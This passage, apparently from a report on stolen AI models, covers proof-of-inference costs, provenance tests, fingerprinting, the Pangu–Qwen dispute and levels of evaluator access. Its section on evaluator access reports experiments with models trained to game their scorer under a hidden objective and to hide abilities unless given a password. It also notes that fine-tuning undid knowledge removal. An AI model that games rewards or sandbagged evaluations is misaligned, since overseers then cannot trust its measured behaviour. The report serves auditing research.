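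Published figures for the cost of such proofs differ enormously. Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights. They assumed that its measured time of 986 seconds covered a single token. *Sable* (2026), which presents a newer system, gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token. For the same answer, that comes to

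$$30.2 \times 10^{-12} \times 13 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}000 \approx 785 \text{ seconds}$$

or 13 minutes. The shorter estimate is probably right. Karvonen and colleagues give zkLLM's proving time as 803 seconds, and this matches the rate in *Sable* almost exactly if the run covered 2,048 tokens.

Sable takes 31 to 48 seconds to prove 2,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, or 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token. Part of the improvement comes from a faster accelerator. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden. FlashProve, another recent system, does guarantee this and runs at a similar speed per active weight. At these speeds, one accelerator can prove only about 40 to 65 tokens a second for a model of this size. A busy accelerator generates text much faster, so a host would probably prove only a sample of its answers.

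Less optimised systems are far slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, on ordinary processors, proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds for a larger one. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer and keeps each part below four kilobytes, but one type of layer takes longer to prove as the model gets wider.

A faster approach is to prove only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the host commits to all its intermediate results and then reveals those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The host must also reveal the weights along that path, and the customer can miss an error elsewhere in the calculation.

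Full proofs usually avoid rounding differences by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. But the host has to convert the model first, and Ong and colleagues warn that the conversion can make the model worse.

| Method | What it proves | What the checker has to have or trust | Current cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Two files are identical | The file | Minutes per file |
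| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded weights with a known hash | The chip's manufacturer and the public serving code | Some loss of speed, mainly from encryption |
| Recomputation | Sampled answers fit the claimed weights and settings | The weights, and recorded values or a seed from the host | A small fraction of the cost of generating the answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The host ran the stated calculation on committed weights | The mathematics and the published commitment | About 30 to 50 seconds per 2,000 tokens for 32 billion weights with the fastest systems |

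### Why this rarely exposes a stolen model

An exact copy has the same hash as the original whether its holder bought, downloaded or stole it. A proof that certain weights produced an answer therefore can't show that the operator obtained them lawfully or that they perform better than the developer's own. Comparing performance requires a benchmark, and luck, selection and leaked questions can distort the results.

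Attestation can at least make such a benchmark credible while the weights stay private. In one design from *Attestable Audit*, an auditing program tests the model inside a protected machine and links the score to the hash. A company like Cursor could use this to show that its retrained model earned its score.

A thief has much less reason to take part. Publishing the hash of an unmodified stolen file would let the developer recognise it immediately, and recording internal values or sharing seeds would also help the developer prove its case. The developer would probably have to rely on the model's text output, which it can get only if the operator offers the model to the public or to someone willing to run the test.

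A stolen model is even harder for the developer to identify if the thief has trained it further, because an identity test checks for an exact match with the original distribution. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after 42 training steps their test reported a difference more than half the time. That result would be correct, since the model had changed, but it wouldn't show whether the new weights came from the old ones.

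## Showing that a modified model descends from the original

A developer needs a provenance test instead of an identity test to recognise a stolen model that the thief has trained further. Researchers have built and checked these tests almost entirely on open-weight models and their lawful derivatives, so the accuracy figures below may not hold when a thief is trying to hide a copy.

### Why similar answers prove little

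Asking both models the same questions and counting how often they agree can miss a derivative that has learned to answer differently. It can also wrongly link unrelated models that agree because they learned from the same text.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) give an example from Pythia, a family of research models with published training records. Two of the models were trained separately, one on a large collection of text and the other on the same collection without duplicates. This unrelated pair scored 0.798 on a published measure of how similar two models' outputs are, while the first model and one of its real fine-tuned derivatives scored only 0.771. A test based on this measure would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with great confidence.

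*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with comparing models' next-token probabilities. Llama 2's probabilities were closer to those of the original LLaMA, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta had trained from Llama 2's weights.

Distillation makes false matches even more likely, because it trains the student to answer like the teacher. The names of distilled models can also mislead. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Qwen models by training Alibaba's Qwen weights on answers from R1, so their weights descend from Qwen but much of their behaviour comes from R1. A provenance test should therefore match them to Qwen. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a distilled Qwen model among those that its fingerprint should link to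 Qwen2.5.

### Comparing two weight files

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the models' weights. Separate training runs start from different random numbers, and Tong and colleagues report in *SeedPrints* that these numbers leave a mark that lasts through large-scale pretraining and later adaptation. A model's weights can be treated as a long list of coordinates that defines a direction. If two models' weights point in nearly the same direction, almost certainly one model started from a copy of the other or both started from a common ancestor. Unrelated models have a similarity close to zero.

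Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test for two models with the same architecture. In each layer, the test compares the incoming weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other, then pairs the units to make the total similarity as high as possible. If one model descends from the other, each unit will usually pair with the unit in the same position, whereas positions match only by chance if the models are unrelated.

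With five units, there are $5! = 120$ possible orders, so unrelated models would match perfectly by luck less than 1% of the time. Real layers are much larger, with about 11,000 units in one layer of the smallest Llama 2. The test uses a rank correlation to measure how well the two orders agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and random orders average zero. For a layer of that size, chance typically produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{11{,}000} \approx 0.01$. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 would occur by luck less than once in ten million comparisons, and the test combines the evidence from all 32 layers.

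The result is a p-value, the probability of getting a match at least this good if the models are unrelated. For unrelated models, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A developer who alleges copying only when the p-value is below 0.001 will therefore do so for one in 1,000 unrelated models. The chance that a suspect model descends from the original also depends on how common such descendants are, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that this chance is 99.9%.

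Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama architecture. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. In the examples with Llama 2, the related models had p-values below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that ordinary software can store, and the unrelated models had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

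The test also confirmed that Miqu came from Llama 2, as Mistral's chief executive had said. Miqu's p-value was again too small to store, even though the leaked file was quantised. Two unrelated models of the same size had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

Heavy retraining therefore doesn't make weights much harder to compare, and reinforcement learning interferes even less. Cursor's report on Composer 2 found that reinforcement learning changes the weights only a little. Outsiders can't compare Composer 2's weights with Kimi K2.5's because Composer 2's are private, but a comparison would probably show a clear match.

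The basic test relies on the units staying in their original order, but someone can reorder them without changing the model's answers, as in the two-unit network earlier. In many language models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and any reordering has to move both sets together. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that pairs the units of the two models twice, once for each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree for related models even after reordering, but there is no reason to expect agreement for unrelated ones.

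This version has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but on 141 unrelated pairs its output behaved like a proper p-value. It also passed a harder test on two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It works across architectures too, and showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. A more recent method, *AWM*, also pairs up weights and is meant for models that have been enlarged or gone through heavy post-training.

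Zhu and colleagues count a distilled student model as unrelated to its teacher if it started from its own random weights, as a test for copied files should. But their tests can't distinguish a model that descends from another from one that only shares an ancestor with it. If Mistral had tested another company's fine-tuned Llama 2 against Miqu, the two would have matched because both came from Llama 2, and Mistral could have accused a company that had never seen its file. To avoid this, Mistral would have to show that the suspect model shares the changes Mistral made to Llama 2.

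### Testing with log-probabilities

A developer can rarely get hold of a suspect's weights. Some endpoints report log-probabilities, however, and these can reveal what a model has memorised.

Kuditipudi and colleagues test for descent using the order of the training data. Developers normally shuffle the data before training, and the trained model assigns slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in training than to those from early on. A derivative inherits this pattern. The developer picks passages from its own training records, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the training order. Because some passages are easier to predict than others, the developer subtracts the log-probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the same passages.

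A model trained independently of the developer's would show this pattern only by chance, even if it learned from exactly the same data, because it saw the data in a different order. The p-value is therefore exact.

The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 passages, the result is about one standard deviation above zero, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high 16% of the time. With a million passages, it is ten standard deviations above zero, and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

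Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, another family with published training records. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting text. All models from other families had p-values above 0.1. The test also seems to have revealed a labelling mistake. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use, showed no sign of having been trained in the documented order ($p = 0.91$) but showed a very strong match to the order of a different dataset ($p \approx 10^{-60}$).

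Further training weakens the pattern without erasing it. One OLMo model still gave a p-value below $10^{-10}$ after another 544 billion tokens of training, though the test took 64 million tokens of queries.

Distillation is a subtler problem than shared data. The p-value is exact for models that are independent of the developer's training run, but a distilled student isn't independent, because it learned from a model that the run produced. The mathematics doesn't rule out the student picking up a trace of the training order from its teacher's answers, though the trace would probably be very weak.

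Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, also test a model's memory, but they plant the memories first. Before releasing the model, the developer fine-tunes it on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles. The developer also trains a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source. To test a suspect, the developer makes slightly altered versions of each planted text by replacing 30% of the tokens with similar ones. A model that has memorised the original should find it much more probable than the altered versions. For a text $x$ with altered versions $x'$, the strength of the memory is

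$$m(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(x')$$

The developer subtracts the reference model's $m(x)$ from the suspect's, because some texts are well written and would score as more natural than their altered versions with any model. For example, if $m(x)$ is 20 for the suspect and 12 for the reference model, the signal is 8. In one set of tests on fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, this correction raised the share of planted texts that the test recognised from 12–16% to 76–79%.

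On unmodified models, EverTracer recognised 97% to 100% of the planted texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that the test wrongly classes as memorised 5% of the texts a model never saw. It should therefore recognise about 5 of the 100 planted texts in an unrelated model. In the worst result after fine-tuning, it still recognised 15 of 100. If the texts are independent, the test would recognise at least 15 in an unrelated model only about once in 7,000 tests.

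The planted texts also survived merging. Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with an unmarked one and could still detect the mark when the marked model contributed only 10%. Pruning, which removes some of the weights, did more damage. The test then recognised between 13% and 72% of the texts, depending on how the researchers chose which weights to remove.

A developer can use EverTracer only if it marked the model before the theft. The endpoint also has to report log-probabilities for text the developer supplies, which many commercial services don't do.

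### Testing with text alone

If the endpoint returns only text, the developer can estimate a token's probability by asking for the next token and checking whether it is the expected one. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this with OLMo and got a p-value of 0.00016 even with only one attempt for each of 3 million passages. They estimated that a test of 8 million short passages would cost $179 at the 2025 price of a small OpenAI model. But at one token per request, the test would take 56 million requests, which a host would probably notice.

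They also tested a method for text that the developer finds, for instance in social media posts, without sending the suspect model any requests. The developer repeats the last part of its training run with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the repeats do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the typical p-value was about 0.001. Each repeat covered roughly 1% of pretraining, which for GPT-4 would have cost about $780,000, based on RAND's figure of $78 million for its training. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as the original pretraining used.

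Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, describe a much cheaper test called TOPF, which needs only 20 answers from the suspect. It uses the developer's own model to judge them:

1. The developer sends the suspect 20 ordinary prompts, such as mathematics and programming problems.
2. The developer's model and three unrelated public models each calculate how probable they find every token of the answers. This gives four sequences of log-probabilities for each answer.
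3. A small neural network turns these sequences into a point in an abstract space. The developer has already trained it to place answers from the same model close together.
4. The developer measures how close the suspect's average point $z$ is to the centre $c_s$ of its own model's answers, compared with the centres $c_m$ of all four models.

The comparison gives the source model a share

$$p_s = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(z,\,c_s)}}{\sum_m e^{\kappa\,\text{sim}(z,\,c_m)}}$$

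where $\text{sim}$ measures similarity and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the test distinguishes between the models. The final score is $p_s \times \text{sim}(z, c_s)$. Suppose $\kappa = 10$ and the suspect has a similarity of 0.5 to each public model. If its similarity to the developer's model is 0.9, the score is 0.85. If it is only 0.6, the score drops to 0.29. A suspect therefore has to resemble the developer's model in absolute terms and also more than it resembles other models.

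Yang and colleagues tried TOPF on six source models:

| Source model | Overall accuracy | Derivatives caught at a 3% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.1% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89.6% | 86.7% |

The first three are reasoning models, whose longer answers give the test more text to analyze. Gao and colleagues' identity test, designed for a different question, detected only 33% of the first model's derivatives at the same false-positive rate.

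The suspect models included copies that had been given new instructions or reference documents, fine-tuned, quantised, or merged with another model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, TOPF ranked every type of derivative above all the unrelated models, except for the one merged model, which it ranked below most of them. This isn't surprising, because merging mixes in another model's behaviour, but one example is little evidence of how often merging would defeat the test.

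The 3% false-positive rate is also uncertain. The published results are consistent with a comparison set of 35 unrelated models for that source, so 3% would be one false alarm. With so few models, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

Yang and colleagues did not test TOPF on distilled models. A distilled student writes answers to which its teacher would assign high probability, which is close to what TOPF measures, so TOPF could well flag the student even though nobody copied any weights. Yang and colleagues recommend using the test as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

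### Watermarks and secret phrases

The best-known planted mark, a text watermark, works on the model's output. For each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the serving software slightly favours one half. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, and 130 would be very unlikely by chance.

A watermark that the developer's software adds to text helps to trace text from the developer's own service, but not a stolen file, because the thief uses different software. A developer can train the watermark into the weights instead, but Zhu and colleagues cite research in which this kind of watermark did not survive further fine-tuning.

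A developer can train a model in advance to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt, then send that prompt to suspect models. Suppose the developer uses ten such prompts and picks each answer at random from a list of 256 words. An unrelated model would get three or more right only about once in 140,000 tests, so the evidence is still convincing if later changes to the model remove seven of the ten answers.

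The developer also has to prove that it chose the phrases in advance. Otherwise, it could search a rival's model for odd answers and claim to have planted them. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) uses cryptographic hashes to tie the fingerprint to its owner, and lists protection against forgery as one of five properties a good fingerprint needs.

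Xu and colleagues compared how well different marks survived ordinary fine-tuning on three public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The table gives the lowest and highest share of each mark that was still detectable:

| Planted mark | Falcon-7B | Llama 2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash phrases | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phrases built from rare tokens | 25–50% | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |
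| EverTracer, one set of news texts | 72–90% | 76–79% | 18–89% | 19–38% |
| EverTracer, another set of news texts | 82–93% | 96–98% | 15–94% | 91–96% |

These tests come from the EverTracer paper, which proposes a rival method. The paper acknowledges that its results for the rare-token phrases differ from those reported by that method's developers, and it used an earlier version of Chain & Hash. Even so, trigger phrases can clearly disappear by accident, so a developer can't treat a missing phrase as evidence that a model doesn't descend from its own. In merging tests with Mistral, the Chain & Hash phrases faded badly even when the marked model contributed 70%, while the rare-token phrases held up better.

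There is less evidence on quantisation. Miqu was quantised and watermarked, but Mistral hasn't said what kind of watermark it used or whether it was still readable in the leaked file. Xu and colleagues' main tests don't cover quantisation. The Miqu weight comparison and TOPF's results suggest that a model's natural features survive quantisation well.

A match on a planted phrase is good evidence that someone copied the weights, and better evidence than general similarity. If a student model was instead trained on the original's ordinary answers, its training data probably didn't include the secret prompt, so it would be unlikely to give the secret answer.

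### How many flagged services are innocent

A test with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong most of the time if stolen models are rare. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 services, of which 2 use a model that descends from its stolen weights. The test catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998. The expected number of flagged services is

$$2 + 998 \times 0.01 \approx 12$$

Only 2 of the 12 flagged services run a derivative, so an accusation against any one of them has a 17% chance of being right. On reasoning models, TOPF had a false-positive rate of about 3% and caught about 90% of derivatives. At those rates, the developer would flag around 32 services, and fewer than 2 of them would be running a derivative.

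The developer can improve these odds by running a second test on the services that the first one flagged. If the second test also has a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only about 0.1 innocent services would be flagged by both on average, and 95% of the remaining accusations would be right. Two tests that rely on similar answers would not give this protection, because a distilled student could be flagged by both for the same reason. A similarity test followed by a test for a secret phrase would work better.

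Testing only services that are already under suspicion also reduces false accusations. If the developer tests ten services whose staff or prices look suspicious, and two of them are guilty, a 1% false-positive rate produces an average of 0.08 false accusations.

False matches by chance are hardly a concern for the tests with exact p-values. A developer who requires a p-value below one in a million would expect about 0.001 false flags among 998 unrelated services. The remaining risks are errors that the p-value doesn't measure, such as those caused by a shared public ancestor or a mislabelled file.

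### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Even when both weight files are public, it can be hard to settle whether one model descends from the other, as an accusation against the Chinese company Huawei shows. On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

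In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) examined the four tables of weights in each layer that control which earlier tokens the model draws on. For each table, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the numbers spread, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves were very similar, with correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four tables, or 0.927 on average. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

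Yoon and colleagues suggested that Huawei had used upcycling and then trained the resulting model further. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying some of its parts many times. As a check, they showed that a model Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own still resembled the original. Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost.

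Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations of its own, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). According to The Decoder, the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

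The copyright line is weak evidence about the weights. Open-source licences commonly require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices, and a company can use Qwen's code to run a model it trained itself.

The correlation is stronger evidence, but it is far from proof. It compares only one summary number per table and layer, discarding nearly all the information in the weights. Models within the Qwen family had correlations of up to 0.9 with each other, not far below 0.927. The main comparison covered just twelve models, too few to show that unrelated models almost never match this closely. Yang and colleagues later tested the same method on known derivatives and found it 70% to 90% accurate, depending on the source model, which is enough to justify further investigation but not a public accusation.

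Both companies had published their weights, so anyone with enough computer memory could have run a more decisive test, such as Zhu and colleagues' comparison of individual units. If Huawei had copied Qwen's layers, many units should still have paired up in both ways. A match would have contradicted Huawei's account of how it trained the model, but it would not have shown theft, because Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B allows others to build on it.

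## What outsiders can do at each level of access

Anyone could have compared the weights of Pangu and Qwen, because their developers had published them. Most outsiders have much less access, often just to a service that answers questions, and whether that is enough depends on what they want to do.

### Six levels of access

The table covers three kinds of outsider: operators who want to make the model perform better, independent evaluators who want to measure what it can do, and the original developer when it examines someone else's copy. Each row adds to the abilities in the rows above it, although real services don't always follow this order. For example, some offer fine-tuning without log-probabilities.

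| Access | Operator | Independent evaluator | Original developer examining a suspected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | Applies published methods to other models | Checks whether published comparisons are fair | Collects clues such as model names and prompt formats |
| Text answers | Builds a harness, samples repeatedly, distils the model | Can show that the model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable to | Runs text-based identity and provenance tests, tries secret phrases |
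| Text, log-probabilities and sampling controls | Tunes the sampling, distils from richer data | Measures performance with fewer requests | Tests for memorised training data |
| Managed fine-tuning service | Trains the model for a narrow task, within the service's rules | Looks for abilities that prompts don't bring out | Gains little |
| Full weights | Trains by any method, merges, compresses, runs the model unsupervised | Inspects and alters the model's internal calculations | Compares the weights directly |
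| Weights, training code, data and staff knowledge | Repeats the training and builds a successor | Checks how the developer trained and tested the model | Traces how the operator made the copy |

Operators can do a lot with only a model's text answers. Poetiq's refinement loop beat Google's own best system on ARC-AGI-2 without access to Gemini's weights.

Log-probabilities mainly save work. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.7. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate this from repeated answers, and after 100 of them the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100} \approx 4.6$ points. With log-probabilities, one request gives the exact figure. The saving is larger for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only text needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing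 it. The advantage is smaller for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the evaluator still has to sample many lines of reasoning.

Log-probabilities make it practical for a developer examining a copy to test what the model has memorised. Without them, EverTracer can't work, and the test of training order needs several times as many requests.

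The scores a language model gives to possible next tokens also reveal the model's width, which is the length $d$ of the list of internal numbers it uses in its last step. That step turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they contain only $d$ independent numbers, so someone who sees enough of them can work out $d$. In 2024, researchers did this with several OpenAI models through the company's paid service, and OpenAI and Google then restricted what their services return.

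A managed fine-tuning service trains the model on examples the customer uploads, then hosts the result. The customer never receives the weights. The service usually offers only a few standard training methods, and can reject the examples or withdraw the finished model.

The biggest change for an operator comes with the full weights. The operator can then design the whole training process, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and nobody can cut off its access. But it also has to provide all the hardware and engineering.

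Having the full weights also helps a developer most when it is trying to prove that a model was derived from its own. Text-based tests such as TOPF sometimes flag unrelated models, but a direct comparison of weights almost never produces a match by chance.

### Published schemes for evaluators

Researchers have mostly designed access schemes for people who evaluate models, not people who run them. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access outside researchers need and argued for structured access, in which a developer offers deeper access through a controlled interface but keeps the weights on its own machines. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the outputs. White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights and internal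 calculations, which allows stronger attacks, closer inspection and fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developer's own test results.

The most detailed scheme comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It combines access to the model with information about it:

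| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning or from versions without safety training | Minimal: the system prompt, a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: log-probabilities, some internal activity, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial: sampling settings, how the developer tests the model | Significant jumps in capability |
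| AL3 | White-box: all internal calculations, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Comprehensive: how the developer built its training data, full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to match three phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Confusingly, the code's "best practice" corresponds to AL1, the lowest level.

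They treat time as a separate part of access. The code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

A thief doesn't fit this scheme well. Someone who stole only the weights has deeper access to the model than most official evaluators and no deadline, but may lack even the system prompt, which evaluators get at AL1. An evaluator can have white-box access without possessing the model, by working at the developer's offices or sending calculations to its servers, but the developer can end that access at any time.

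*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has advantages of its own. The same test works on any model, whatever its design, and the results show how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box tests aren't enough. A correct answer proves that a model can solve a problem, but a wrong answer may only reflect a poor prompt. An evaluator can therefore use text answers alone to show that an outsider's service does better than the developer's product on a set of tasks, but needs at least the ability to fine-tune the developer's model to show that it could not do as well with a little more effort.

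### What evaluators miss with less access

In March 2025, Anthropic described one of a few experiments that have tested how much difference access makes. Researchers had trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send requests to the model, and failed.

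This is suggestive, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, because the successful teams had both, and searching the data was one of the methods that worked.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting revealed the hidden ability without the password. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the most strongly locked models. An evaluator with only text access would have concluded that these models were bad at programming. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's game with five models, in which a single training example restored the hidden abilities.

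Che and colleagues (2025) studied models from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested five attacks that used only prompts and six that changed the model's internal calculations or weights. They found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo even the best removal methods. A developer that tests its safeguards only with prompts could therefore badly underestimate what someone with stolen weights could do.

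In all of these experiments, researchers deliberately built or altered the models. The results show that evaluators with less access can miss important abilities, but not how often this happens with ordinary frontier models.

More access helps only evaluators who have the means to use it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it because, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. The assessors' comments still led to changes in the training process.

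### What the weights don't reveal about research

Full weights give a thief the finished model but no record of how the developer made it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), calls this missing knowledge "algorithmic insights", which it defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Unlike weights, which can sit in a single file, these insights are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories.

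A complete set of insights is therefore hard to steal, but a single valuable one can be very easy to take, because a thief may need only a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of attacking insights, compared with 38 for weights in RAND's earlier study. Their main recommendation is to limit how many people and systems hold a complete insight, which is called compartmentalisation. Against the most capable states, this could require isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work.

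Someone who stole Composer 2.5's weights would get the benefit of Cursor's training with hints. They couldn't work out the method from the weights, even though Cursor could explain the basic idea in a few sentences.

Evidence suggests that stolen weights reveal at least three things besides the architecture. Banerjee writes that they reveal the architecture "but not much else" about a developer's research. He offers no data, and a reader objected in a comment that a thief might also learn something about the training data.

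Comparing models' weights can show how the models are related. Zhu and colleagues used this method to show which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build a smaller model. A thief with several models from one company could use it to learn which ones the company had trained from scratch and which it had cut down or built up from others.

Weights also contain some of the training data. In 2023, researchers without access to ChatGPT's weights spent about $200 on requests and got it to repeat more than 10,000 memorised passages. Those passages are a tiny sample of the full dataset, and they don't show how the developer filtered the data or in what proportions it mixed them. Statistical tests for whether a passage was in the training data are less useful to a thief than to the developer, because the tester must already have the passage.

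Anyone who runs the weights can read the model's raw reasoning, which commercial services often hide or summarise. The reasoning can show which problem-solving habits the training encouraged, and a thief can use it to train other models.

Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could ask the model about them. The reader doubted that developers include such documents in the training data. Even if they do, the thief would have trouble telling whether the model was recalling a real secret or making up a plausible one.

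A lawful release gives some idea of how much outsiders still lack once they have the weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with a paper describing its training, but without the training data or code. Hugging Face started a project that month to rebuild the missing parts. Around the same time, researchers at Berkeley followed the published approach to train a model with 3 billion weights to solve Countdown puzzles, for about $30 and without using R1's weights. For people who wanted to learn how to train reasoning models, a description of the method was more useful than the weights, and a stolen file would come without one. Banerjee therefore seems right about training methods, though "not much else" is too strong.

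Knowing the training methods matters little to someone who only wants to run the stolen model, but a great deal to someone who wants to build the next one, because they can use the methods again. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of these methods too. A strong stolen model could also help to reinvent them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent finding that Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development significantly.

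### Evaluators inside the companies

A few independent evaluators now have access to the kind of information that weights don't contain. Apollo Research argues for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught it.

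Anthropic allows outsiders the most access. In October 2026, it began giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

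The first results came out on 5 November. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these details could help rival companies speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check it.

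On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table also draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable limits |
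|---|---|---|
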